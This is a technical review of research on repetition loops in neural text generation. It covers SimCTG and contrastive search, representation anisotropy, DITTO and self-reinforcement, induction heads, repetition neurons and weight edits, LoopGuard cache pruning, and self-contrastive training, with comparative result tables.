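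The similarity of a vector to itself is always 1, so each pair adds to the sum the amount by which its similarity exceeds 1 − ρ, where the constant ρ is the margin, or nothing if it doesn't exceed it. Su and colleagues chose ρ = 0.5, so a pair with a similarity of 0.95 adds 0.45 and a pair with a similarity of 0.4 adds nothing. With ρ = 0, the term is always zero. They tried margins from 0.1 to 1 on GPT-2 small, and all gave slightly better perplexity than the likelihood loss, with 0.5 the best.

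SimCTG's contrastive term uses only human text and does not depend on which token comes next. As written, it pushes apart even the vectors of two occurrences of the same word. It adds about 1.5% to the computation of ordinary fine-tuning.

The SimCTG loss spreads the vectors apart. After fine-tuning on WikiText-103, the average similarity between vectors within a text was 0.86 for the likelihood baseline and 0.18 for SimCTG. Nearly all of the difference was in the last layer.

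### Contrastive search

Contrastive search considers the k most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(v) = (1-\alpha)\,p(v) \;-\; \alpha \max_{j}\, s(h_v, h_{x_j})$$

Here p(v) is the candidate's probability, and $h_v$ is the vector the network produces for the candidate when it is appended to the text. The second term, the degeneration penalty, uses the highest similarity between $h_v$ and any earlier token's vector. With α = 0, the method is greedy decoding. Su and colleagues used k = 8 and α = 0.6 on WikiText-103. The method is deterministic and runs about as fast as beam search of the same width.

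Suppose a text so far ends with the sentence "We are going to crash." The model gives "We" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "The" 0.1. The table shows the scores of both candidates at α = 0.6, for a model whose vectors are spread out and one whose vectors are crowded. The similarities are invented.

| Candidate | Probability | Similarity, spread vectors | Score | Similarity, crowded vectors | Score |
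|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We" | 0.6 | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.98 | −0.35 |
| "The" | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.93 | −0.52 |

Contrastive search picks "The" and avoids the repeat when the vectors are spread out, but when they are crowded together, both candidates get almost the same penalty, so it picks the more probable one and the loop can start. In general, at α = 0.6, it picks a less probable candidate only if that candidate's similarity is lower by more than two thirds of the gap in probability. If all similarities lie within 0.05 of one another, the penalty can outweigh a probability gap of at most 0.075, and contrastive search is nearly the same as greedy decoding.

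### The loss and the decoding method apart

Su and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on WikiText-103 for 40,000 steps with each loss. They used prefixes of 32 tokens and continuations of 128, so the rates are not directly comparable with those from the usual 50 and 100. The unlikelihood column combines the token-level and sequence-level versions. All rows except the first give rep-4:

| | Likelihood | SimCTG | Unlikelihood |
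|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 24.3 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.621 | 0.602 | 0.080 |
| Beam search | 0.666 | 0.646 | 0.029 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Contrastive search | 0.324 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

Training with the SimCTG loss but keeping greedy decoding lowers rep-4 from 0.621 to 0.602, a difference that could be chance, since each model was trained only once. Keeping the original loss and switching to contrastive search halves rep-4. With both changes, rep-4 falls to the rate in human text, 0.003, so on this model the loss is useful mainly because it makes contrastive search work well.

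Reader ratings show the same pattern. Five graders scored continuations of 200 prefixes from 1 to 5. With nucleus sampling, the likelihood and SimCTG models scored about the same on fluency, at 3.32 and 3.34. With contrastive search, the likelihood model scored 2.29 and the SimCTG model scored 3.57. Human text scored 3.71.

In one example, Su and colleagues gave the SimCTG model an opening about a video game's reviews and decoded with beam search. The opening's vectors were well spread, but the model still kept repeating that the game's graphics were "too simplistic".

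Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small with the usual lengths. SimCTG had a rep-4 of 0.495 under greedy decoding, against 0.509 for the baseline, and 0.595 under beam search, against 0.617. With contrastive search and five candidates, SimCTG's rep-4 fell to 0.009, slightly below the 0.011 for human text. The small gain in perplexity did not recur, with 18.1 for SimCTG and 18.0 for the baseline. They did not try contrastive search on the baseline, so only Su and colleagues' table shows the effect of the decoding method alone.

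SimCTG with contrastive search had a rep-4 near the human rate, but readers in Jiang and colleagues' study judged its text less fluent than text from contrastive token learning, by 54% to 28%, and more repetitive, by 46% to 18%. Repeated single words may explain the second judgement, because SimCTG's rep-1 was 0.319, compared with 0.221 for contrastive token learning.

### Which models are anisotropic

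The appendix to Su and colleagues' paper already contained a hint that GPT-2 small is unusual. GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned by likelihood alone, had an average similarity of only 0.20, and a network the size of GPT-2 small that they trained from scratch on WikiText-103 had an average of 0.22. Contrastive search worked on both without the SimCTG loss.

*Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su and Collier, 2022) followed this up by measuring isotropy in 38 models across 16 languages, ranging from 117 million to 30 billion parameters. It defined isotropy as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between token representations within a text. GPT-2 small scored 0.10 and GPT-2 medium 0.25, while GPT-2 large scored 0.70 and GPT-2 XL 0.72. Every other model scored above 0.5. Earlier claims that language models of this kind are anisotropic had relied on GPT-2 small.

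Su and Collier then tested whether the SimCTG loss is needed by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on WikiText-103 with and without it and decoding both models with contrastive search. Diversity, the score that Quark rewards (higher means less repetition), was 0.922 with the loss and 0.925 without. MAUVE was 0.853 with the loss and 0.857 without. Readers preferred the model with the loss in 27% of comparisons and the model without it in 28%, and called the rest ties. Su and Collier conclude that the loss may be unnecessary for isotropic models but is indispensable for GPT-2 small.

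Their result for contrastive search is more favourable than Jiang and colleagues'. Readers preferred GPT-2 Large's text under contrastive search to its text under nucleus sampling by 64% to 20%, and rated it level with human writing, with ties in 58% of comparisons. In the earlier ratings by Su and colleagues, human text scored higher than a SimCTG-trained GPT-2 Large on coherence, by 3.70 to 3.33, so the tie with human writing calls for some caution.

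Whether anisotropy is rare depends partly on which models and layers one examines. Godey and colleagues found it in at least some layers of nearly all the transformers they examined, including speech models and models that read single characters. They argue that it comes from self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on other positions in its input. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) notes the conflict with Su and Collier.

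Measuring each layer separately resolves much of the conflict. In *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024), Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot measured several families of models and found that most layers are anisotropic to some extent at every size. The last layer, which Su and Collier scored, is either nearly isotropic or highly anisotropic. In Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints, only the models with 160 million parameters or fewer had an anisotropic last layer. The anisotropy appeared abruptly late in training, at about the point where the models' predictions began to get worse. Godey and colleagues attribute this to vectors of fewer than 1,000 numbers, which they argue are too short to represent all the distributions a language model needs.

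That might account for GPT-2 small, but it can't be the full explanation. The GPT-Neo and OPT families of open models each include one about the size of GPT-2 small, and these scored 0.68 and 0.75 in Su and Collier's test. GPT-2 medium is anisotropic even though its vectors have 1,024 numbers.

Some newer models are also anisotropic. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports that a training penalty on cosine similarity lowered the last layer's average cosine similarity by 0.62 in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, across ten languages, so the average must have been roughly that high before. The paper also finds that representations are more crowded together in languages with less training data, so a test on English alone could miss the problem.

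### What remains of the claim about loops

SimCTG cut the average similarity between vectors from 0.86 to 0.18, which should have reduced repetition if crowded vectors caused the loops. Greedy rep-4 barely changed, and Jiang and colleagues got the same result.

GPT-2 Large loops heavily under greedy decoding even though its vectors are already spread out, which doesn't fit the prediction that such models should loop less. Su and Collier measured its diversity under greedy decoding at 0.054, which means that around 60% of its sequences of two to four tokens were repeats. Contrastive search raised diversity to 0.925 with no additional training. The loops that Holtzman and colleagues counted also came from GPT-2 Large.

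Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave models only the last two tokens as context, always took the top prediction, and counted how many of 96 random starts ended with one token repeating forever. The share was 43% for Pythia-160M and 46% for Pythia-410M. Only the smaller model's last layer is anisotropic, yet the two fell into these loops about equally often. The setting is very artificial, and Vera Zúñiga warns that the measure is not rep-n. The paper also sorts current explanations of loops into two families, one about repetition in the training text and one about copying mechanisms inside the network, and neither includes anisotropy.

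A looping text repeats the same words in much the same contexts, so the network produces similar vectors for them. High similarity inside a loop could therefore be a result of the looping rather than its cause. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that crowding among vectors may help a model generalise.

The case for SimCTG is narrower and rests on contrastive search, which can steer away from a repeat only if the model's vectors distinguish the candidate tokens. Su and Collier found that the degeneration penalty hardly varied between candidates in GPT-2 small and medium, but varied much more in the two larger models. This is a good reason to train GPT-2 small with SimCTG before using contrastive search. With greedy decoding, the SimCTG loss has shown no useful effect on loops.

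## DITTO and the self-reinforcement of repeated sentences

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning to Break the Loop* that a sentence becomes more probable to a model each time it appears in the context, an effect they call self-reinforcement. They built a training method called DITTO (from "pseudo-repetition penalization") to remove it.

### Repeating a sentence a hundred times

Xu and colleagues began by observing that their model repeated whole sentences back to back more often than it repeated single words or phrases. Given an opening about a lunar crater, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. By contrast, only 0.02% of sentences in WikiText-103 repeat the one before.

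To measure self-reinforcement, Xu and colleagues took a sentence, added up to 100 copies after it, and recorded the probability the model gave to each token. They supplied the copies themselves because loops that a model writes often contain small changes or stray markers, which makes the repetitions hard to compare. This also let them test whether the effect holds for sentences the model would never write. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from a collection of books, and 1,000 strings of random words.

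They computed three measures for each copy:

- The average token probability is the mean probability of the tokens in that copy.
- The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were in the first occurrence of the sentence.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that are more probable than in the first occurrence and are also the model's top prediction, so that greedy decoding would choose them.

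In the text "I love oranges. I love oranges.", if the probability of "oranges" rises from 0.1 the first time to 0.3 the second, that counts as an increase. The second "oranges" counts as a winner only if no other word has a probability above 0.3 at that point.

After one repetition, over 90% of the token probabilities had risen in all three sets, including the random strings. The measures kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Sentences from Wikipedia and books started with higher probabilities than the random strings, and their probabilities rose faster and reached higher values. When Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also rose faster and reached higher values.

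The effect also appears in newer models. Chen and Wang tested eleven recent models and found that, after 200 repetitions, the odds in favour of the typical repeated token were between about 400 to 1 and 66 million to 1. The odds rose fastest in the first few repetitions.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found self-reinforcement in loops that models entered on their own. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and decoded greedily. The 1.4-billion-parameter model repeated itself in 82% of cases. The probability it assigned to the repeated text was already high in the first round and rose from one round to the next. When the prompt consisted only of the repeated text, the probability began much lower and jumped once the context contained two copies.

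### From one repeated sentence to a loop

Suppose a model has just written "We are going to crash." with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. The words in that sentence therefore probably had high probabilities to begin with. If the model writes "We" again, the context matches the earlier sentence, and the probability of "are" rises above its previous value. Since "are" was the top prediction before, it very likely is again. The same applies to each later word, so the model completes a second copy. Two copies raise the probabilities further, which makes a third even more likely.

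This is a better explanation of why a loop continues than of why it begins. Something must first make "We" the most likely token after the full stop. The three measures are also averages over the tokens of a sentence, while a loop needs every token to be the most likely at its position. In a 20-token sentence with a winner rate of 95%, one token on average is still less likely than an alternative, and greedy decoding would choose the alternative and break the repetition.

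Chen and Wang's measurements show how far apart the typical token and the weakest one can be. The typical token had a probability above 0.9 after one repetition. It took between 5 and 71 repetitions, depending on the model, before half the sentences had every token at that level. (Greedy decoding needs only the top rank, so it can get stuck sooner.)

Xu and colleagues give two reasons why sampling can escape repetition loops. Sampled sentences contain less probable words, so their probabilities start lower and rise less with repetition. A random draw can also pick a different word before the loop is established. For example, if each word of a ten-word sentence has a probability of 0.7 the second time, greedy decoding always repeats the sentence, because no other word can have a probability above 0.3, while sampling repeats all ten words only about 3% of the time.

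A single different word may be enough to stop the repetition, because the rise in the probability of repeating depends on the new sentence matching the old one up to that point. Xu and colleagues use this to explain the self-recovery that He and colleagues observed, since that experiment used plain sampling, which can pick a different word.

Mahaut and Franzon found that nucleus sampling reduced repetition less when the prompt contained more copies of the repeated text. With p below 0.5, nearly all continuations still contained a repeat, though often of different words.

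### The DITTO loss

DITTO trains the model on artificial loops. The program picks a sentence from a training article, keeps the preceding text as a prefix, and repeats the sentence until the text reaches 1,536 tokens, the longest input used in training. For token l in copy n, the loss is

$$L_{n,l} = -\log\bigl(1 - |\,p_{n,l} - \lambda\, p_{n-1,l}\,|\bigr)$$

where $p_{n,l}$ is the probability of the token in this copy and $p_{n-1,l}$ its probability in the copy before, which training treats as a fixed number. The loss is zero when the token is exactly λ times as probable as it was one copy earlier. With λ = 1, repetition would leave the probabilities level. Xu and colleagues used λ = 0.5 on WikiText-103, so the probability should halve with each copy. The first occurrence of the sentence carries no penalty.

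The example below uses invented starting probabilities for one word. The last column assumes that training succeeds completely and doesn't change the word's probability at its first occurrence.

| Occurrence | Probability before training | Target | Loss | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | – | – | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
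| Fourth | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The targets change during training because each is half the word's current probability at its previous occurrence. The target for the third occurrence starts at 0.35, half of the second's 0.70, and drops to 0.10 once the second's probability has fallen to 0.20. If each occurrence from the third onward then met its target, the word's probability would be 0.0004 by the eleventh.

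The loss at first acts mainly on the early copies. When a probability p is above its target t, the downward push on the logit is

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{1-p+t}$$

which is 0.42 for the second occurrence in the table and only about 0.10 for the fourth, although the model is most confident there. Unlikelihood would push the fourth down by 0.95. As the earlier copies become less probable, the later targets fall too and the push grows, to almost 0.5 for the fourth occurrence when its target reaches 0.05. In a real network the copies share parameters, so they probably fall more or less together.

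Because of the absolute value, the loss also raises a probability that is below its target. When Xu and colleagues removed this effect by penalising only probabilities above the target, the model gave a sentence almost no probability of recurring after its first occurrence. Greedy rep-4 fell slightly further, from 0.220 to 0.193, but MAUVE dropped from 0.77 to 0.66. They suspect that this version suppresses necessary repetition.

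Half of the updates use the DITTO loss, and the other half use the likelihood loss on ordinary text, where names and set phrases recur. Xu and colleagues hope that this mixture teaches the model to distinguish useful repetition from useless repetition. Other proportions worked less well.

Pasting copies is much faster than generating them, so DITTO can train on long loops that would be slow to generate for sequence-level unlikelihood. The length matters because when the artificial loops stopped at 150 tokens, the trained model gave repeated sentences a low probability at first, but the probability gradually rose as the repetition continued.

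### Results on a 16-layer transformer

Xu and colleagues tested DITTO on the 16-layer transformer from Welleck and colleagues' experiments, not on GPT-2. The model was trained from scratch on WikiText-103, with whole words as tokens. They compare its size, 750 million parameters, to that of GPT-2 Large. But GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, and this model's 16 layers hold only about 200 million parameters. Most of the rest must be vectors for the words in the model's vocabulary.

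They trained this model by likelihood, then fine-tuned the version with the best perplexity for 10,000 steps with DITTO. These are the averages of three runs with greedy decoding, using the usual prefixes and continuations:

| | rep-4 | Duplicate sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.442 | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 0.283 | 7.4% | 27.0 | 0.57 |
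| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 0.076 | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| ScaleGrad | 0.230 | 5.2% | 25.8 | 0.74 |
| DITTO | 0.220 | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 0.011 | 0.01% | – | – |

DITTO removes four fifths of the duplicate sentences but only half of the duplicate four-grams, which leaves rep-4 at twenty times the human rate. That fits its training, which contains only exact copies of whole sentences. In one sample, the DITTO model wrote "The Daily Mail called for the police to be withdrawn", then began the same sentence again but continued it differently. Given the same opening, the ScaleGrad model kept repeating "on the grounds that it had not acted" within a single sentence.

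Unlikelihood with both penalties repeats far less than DITTO but has a much lower MAUVE score. Xu and colleagues say that its continuations usually have little to do with the prefix. They may be right, but MAUVE compares whole sets of texts, so a continuation that fits a different prefix would not necessarily lower the score.

DITTO is the only method in the table that improves perplexity. Two other versions of its loss, including the one that suppressed nearly all repeats, also ended with perplexities of about 24.3 to 24.4, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the exact form of the penalty. Some of it may have come from the extra likelihood updates rather than the penalty.

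With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, DITTO had a rep-4 of 0.010, compared with 0.011 for human text and 0.014 for the likelihood baseline. DITTO avoided the excessive reduction in repetition seen with ScaleGrad (0.004) and the two unlikelihood penalties together (0.001). Its MAUVE score was 0.96, against 0.94 for the baseline.

Xu and colleagues also had three English speakers compare continuations of 100 prefixes. These are the shares of judgements in favour of DITTO, all statistically significant:

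| DITTO against | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 84% | 65% |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 80% | 71% |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 65% | 62% |
| ScaleGrad | 68% | 63% |

The sampling column is more informative. The baseline hardly loops with sampling, so readers must have preferred DITTO's text mostly for reasons other than reduced looping. None of the comparisons included human text.

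In news summarisation, where loops are a smaller problem, Xu and colleagues preferred a milder penalty with λ = 0.9. It raised the overlap with human summaries from 44.1 to 44.4 points. A later rerun of DITTO on GPT-2 produced weaker results than those on the 16-layer model.

### How much self-reinforcement explains

Xu and colleagues repeated the sentence-pasting experiment on the trained models. The probabilities still rose with nearly every copy under unlikelihood and ScaleGrad, but fell rapidly under DITTO.

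In the table of greedy results, unlikelihood with both penalties reached a rep-4 of 0.076 although self-reinforcement persisted, while DITTO removed self-reinforcement and still had a rep-4 of 0.220. A model can evidently avoid most loops within 100 tokens by not starting them, even if it would be unable to stop one. It can also keep repeating phrases after it has learned not to repeat sentences. Self-reinforcement is good evidence about why sentence loops last, but it accounts for a smaller part of the repetition that rep-4 measures.

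Xu and colleagues say they have not explained the rise, and they leave open whether it comes from the network's architecture or from language. Vera Zúñiga notes that some researchers trace self-reinforcement to repetition in the training text. Others have looked for the mechanism inside the network.

### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part processes each position by means of many small units called neurons. The best-known mechanism for copying is a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains it with the sequence A B C A B, which the model should continue with C:

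1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now also records that B came before.
2. At the second B, a head in a later layer looks for a position that records a preceding B. It finds C and raises the probability of C.

The head in the later layer is called an induction head. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads damages the ability to use patterns in the context. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

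Induction heads could explain self-reinforcement, since each further copy of a sentence gives them another place to find the next word. Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute self-reinforcement to these heads. If the heads are the cause, removing them should weaken loops.

The evidence that induction heads cause repetition loops is poor. The LessWrong post *Ablating induction heads leads to an increase in local repetition* reports the opposite for GPT-2 small, with similar findings for GPT-2 medium. Its author examined whether the result could be explained by how widely the heads spread their attention, and got mixed results. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, attributed loops to induction heads, but a later version of that paper was withdrawn by its author.

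Mahaut and Franzon's measurements suggest that loops don't depend on copying heads alone. When the prompt contained only repeated text, a few heads contributed most to continuing it, and others counteracted it. In loops that arose after ordinary text, nearly all heads contributed a little. Two heads were active in both cases, but in the natural loops they became fully active only after about two rounds. A natural loop may therefore start some other way and engage the copying mechanism once there is something to copy. Mahaut and Franzon observed the heads but did not remove any, so this remains a conjecture.

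### Repetition neurons and edited weights

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied the feed-forward neurons of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They had each model generate 1,000 texts with loops and compared every neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before and after the repetition began. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the loop went on. Most were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers.

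Hiraoka and Inui then switched these neurons off when a loop began, in 100 new texts per model. This prevented up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, and raised perplexity only slightly.

Raising the activity of these neurons in texts without loops made many of the texts repeat. In an example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence normally, then began copying sentences from before the intervention. Raising the activity of randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, though fewer. Evidently any kind of disturbance can make a network repeat itself, which might also be why removing induction heads from GPT-2 increased repetition.

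Two later studies took a similar approach. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and reduced repetition by suppressing these combinations. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off repetition neurons and induction heads, separately and together. By choosing targets according to their depth in the network, they could reduce repetition while preserving the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

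In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) permanently changed weights in Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes get stuck when a user asks for a long list. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model listed 47, most of them correctly, and then gave "Volans" for all the rest.

They found a single neuron in this model whose effect they could reverse to eliminate all 13 loops in 128 answers. However, they had used those same prompts to choose the neuron. These are the results on new random seeds and six new prompts, with 96 answers per model:

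| Gemma 4 model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed | 6 | 4 |
| E2B | One neuron reversed, another amplified | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons switched off | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | Three blocks of neurons ("experts") switched off | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 13 | 3 |

The one-neuron edit fixed five loops and introduced three new ones, so it had no clear effect. The E4B result is the most convincing, because five random edits of the same size all left more loops than the chosen edit. For the 26B model, random edits did about as well as the chosen one. All the remaining evidence comes from four prompts that paraphrase earlier ones, since neither the original nor the edited models looped on the other two prompts.

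Stopping the loop didn't always produce a good answer. The E2B model with two edited neurons ended fewer answers properly and left out more list items. With a longer limit, the larger models often replaced exact repetition with endless self-correction. One kept returning to the title of a television episode and wrote "I am looping". Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the model lacks the fact it needs, which edits against repetition can't supply.

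They also compared editing 100 neurons with preference training, using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and 400 prompts. The original model looped on 181 prompts, the edited model on 104 and the preference-trained model on none. After preference training, the answers to 113 of those 181 prompts still ran to the length limit. Longer training brought some loops back and sharply lowered scores on six of seven other tests.

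### The residual stream

The residual stream is the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer at each position, with each layer adding its own contribution. In *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a loop in this stream, mainly in models that take both images and text. They induced loops with specially designed images and prompts. The signs appeared in the first four layers, earlier than the middle and final layers where Hiraoka and Inui had found most repetition neurons.

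Zhang and colleagues then weakened the most affected numbers at one early layer, which reduced the share of looping answers by 57% on average. The effect varied widely. In one model, the edit stopped every loop caused by images, but 60% of answers to one type of hostile prompt still looped. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested cause and effect more directly, pairing each looping prompt with a normal one that differed only in its ending. Replacing the affected numbers with those from the normal run stopped 80% of the loops, compared with 40% when they replaced randomly chosen numbers. Adding the difference to a normal run cut the output off after about two tokens but never started a loop. The early signal therefore seems to help sustain these loops but isn't enough to cause one. The sample may be tiny, because the reported rates and average lengths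 fit a test on five prompts.

### Attention during a loop

*Circular Reasoning*, by Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), found that shortly before reasoning models visibly began to repeat statements, the share of attention going to earlier copies of the same tokens rose abnormally. This timing does not show that the rise causes the loop.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes what the model can attend to. During generation, the results of earlier computations for each token are stored in a cache, which the attention heads read. In long loops, some heads concentrated on the most recent, repetitive stretch. When LoopGuard detects such a loop, it deletes the repetitive stretch from the cache and keeps the beginning of the prompt, a thin sample of the older text and a little of the recent text.

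They tested LoopGuard on two models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops. Without LoopGuard, 93.5% to 100% of outputs looped until they reached the 2,500-token limit, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with it. Deleting cache entries throughout, without waiting for a loop, still left 80% of outputs looping.

LoopGuard comes closest of these interventions to testing self-reinforcement, because it removes the repeated text from the context without changing the weights. If the copies in the context sustain the loop, deleting them should end it. It usually did, though LoopGuard typically had to intervene three to five times per text. The test counted an output as a loop only if it ran almost to the limit, so a text that repeated itself for a while and then recovered could still count as a success.

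## Self-contrastive training and the patterns learned first

Self-reinforcement does not explain why loops begin. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) argue that likelihood training teaches simple repetitive patterns before subtler ones, and that training usually stops while the repetitive patterns still dominate. They propose self-contrastive training, which uses an early copy of the model to find the repeats that the later one should avoid. A 2025 study of reasoning models reached a similar diagnosis in a different way.

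### Repetition over the course of training

Earlier work had found that neural networks fit the simple, smooth parts of a function before the fine detail. Guan and Huang suspected that repeating earlier tokens is one of the simple parts. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on only 1,000 passages from WikiText-103, repeated 100 times, so that they could follow the model from its untrained state to overfitting. At each stage they gave it human text and checked whether its top prediction had already appeared in that text.

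Early in training, the model's top prediction at about 90% of positions was a token that had already appeared in the text. The model only gradually learned to predict new tokens where the writer had used them, and it kept predicting repeats throughout training where the writer had repeated a token. Its accuracy also rose faster on repeated tokens than on new ones.

The loss on held-out articles began to rise at step 1,500, when training would normally stop. At that point the model still predicted far more repeats than human text contains. Given an opening about the actor Robert Boulter, it wrote a few sentences and then kept repeating "the building". By step 6,000 this loop had disappeared and repetition was close to the human rate, but the model called Boulter "she" and the text made little sense. Carlsson and colleagues' hyperfitted models also stopped looping after training well past the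 usual point, but they wrote good prose, perhaps because they had started from pretrained models.

The 90% figure probably doesn't show copying from the context. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models of GPT-2 small's size from scratch on web text. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens these models generated were "the", commas or full stops. A model that always predicts "the" scores as highly repetitive on Guan and Huang's measure because most passages soon contain the word, even though the model ignores the context.

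Top predictions also cannot show that a model overestimates the probability of a repeat. In an earlier example, writers reused a certain word 20% of the time and otherwise chose evenly among 1,000 new words. A model with exactly the right probabilities would still rank the reused word first every time.

### Other evidence on the order of learning

Chang and colleagues also followed repetition through much longer training. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". The share of completions that used the same three-word phrase at least three times fell from 10.8% after 10,000 steps to 6.0% after 100,000 and 4.7% after a million, so a hundredfold increase in training cut this repetition by only about half.

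In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that models' predictions first resembled a table of word frequencies, then tables of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. They saw this progression in over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two designs other than the transformer. This supports the general claim that models learn short patterns first, though the finding isn't specific to repetition.

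Gopalani and Hu (2025) tested repetition more directly in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* by training tiny transformers on puzzles such as adding each pair of neighbours in a list of numbers. Within about 50 training steps, about 80% of the numbers in the models' outputs matched the next number. This share fell as the models learned which inputs to attend to. When the task was to repeat one number, the loss fell without the long delay seen on other tasks, so repetition seems easy to learn. In a task whose correct answers never contained the same number twice in a row, the models still used only a few different numbers early in training.

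Similarly, early Pythia checkpoints answered many questions by repeating a single token, such as a line break. Gopalani and Hu do not determine why models show this repetition early in training.

### The self-contrastive loss

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 with the likelihood loss for one pass over the training data, and keep a frozen copy as the checkpoint.
2. Continue training from there. At each position, look up the checkpoint's top prediction. The position is a wrong repeat if that token has already appeared in the text and the real next token has not.
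3. At wrong repeats, add the checkpoint's logits, multiplied by a constant λ, to those of the model in training, and compute the likelihood loss from the sum. At all other positions, use the ordinary loss.
4. Stop when the loss on the validation set is lowest, and generate text with the trained model alone.

With $u$ for the logits of the model in training and $u^{(0)}$ for those of the checkpoint, the loss is

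$$L_t = -\log \frac{e^{\,u_{x_t} + w_t u^{(0)}_{x_t}}}{\sum_i e^{\,u_i + w_t u^{(0)}_i}}$$

where $w_t = \lambda$ at wrong repeats and 0 elsewhere. Guan and Huang set λ to 4.

The effect resembles that of ScaleGrad. During training, the checkpoint's logits raise the probability of the repeated token, so the model has to learn to lower it to predict the correct token. Generation leaves out the checkpoint's logits, which makes the model less likely to repeat. ScaleGrad boosts every token already used by the same factor, whereas here the boost depends on the probability the checkpoint gives each token.

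In the earlier example, the correct token has a probability of 0.2, a used token has 0.6, and thousands of others share the remaining 0.2. The used token is three times as probable as the correct one, and the checkpoint's logits multiply that ratio by 3⁴, or 81. When training resumes from the checkpoint, the correct token gets a push of almost +1 and the used token almost −1, compared with +0.80 and −0.60 under likelihood alone. Even once the model prefers the correct token to the used one by 81 to 1, the correct token still gets a push of about +0.5. This penalty is severe, but ordinary training at the positions where writers do repeat themselves works against it.

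Under Guan and Huang's formula, the loss can't push down a correct token, because the push on that token is 1 minus a probability and can't be negative. They write, however, that the loss may also push down a correct token if it is dull.

### Results on articles and stories

Guan and Huang fine-tuned GPT-2 small on WikiText-103 and on WritingPrompts, a collection of stories and the prompts they respond to. They gave the model 50-token prefixes and let it continue up to a total of 512 tokens, much further than in the usual test. The table gives the results with greedy decoding. The first two columns show how many of the generated tokens had already appeared among the previous 16 or 128 tokens.

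| | Within 16 | Within 128 | Distinct 4-grams | MAUVE | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WikiText-103** | | | | | |
| Likelihood | 41% | 83% | 24% | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 34% | 77% | 32% | 0.07 | 3.2 |
| ScaleGrad | 30% | 66% | 47% | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| Self-contrastive | 23% | 62% | 58% | 0.17 | 6.5 |
| Human text | 17% | 46% | 84% | 1 | 18.3 |
| **WritingPrompts** | | | | | |
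| Likelihood | 71% | 89% | 11% | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 59% | 86% | 14% | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| ScaleGrad | 52% | 76% | 24% | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| Self-contrastive | 35% | 74% | 32% | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| Human text | 16% | 42% | 90% | 1 | 24.0 |

Self-contrastive training produces the text closest to human text on every measure, but the gap is still large. It helps most with short-range repetition. Over 128 tokens, it is only slightly better than ScaleGrad.

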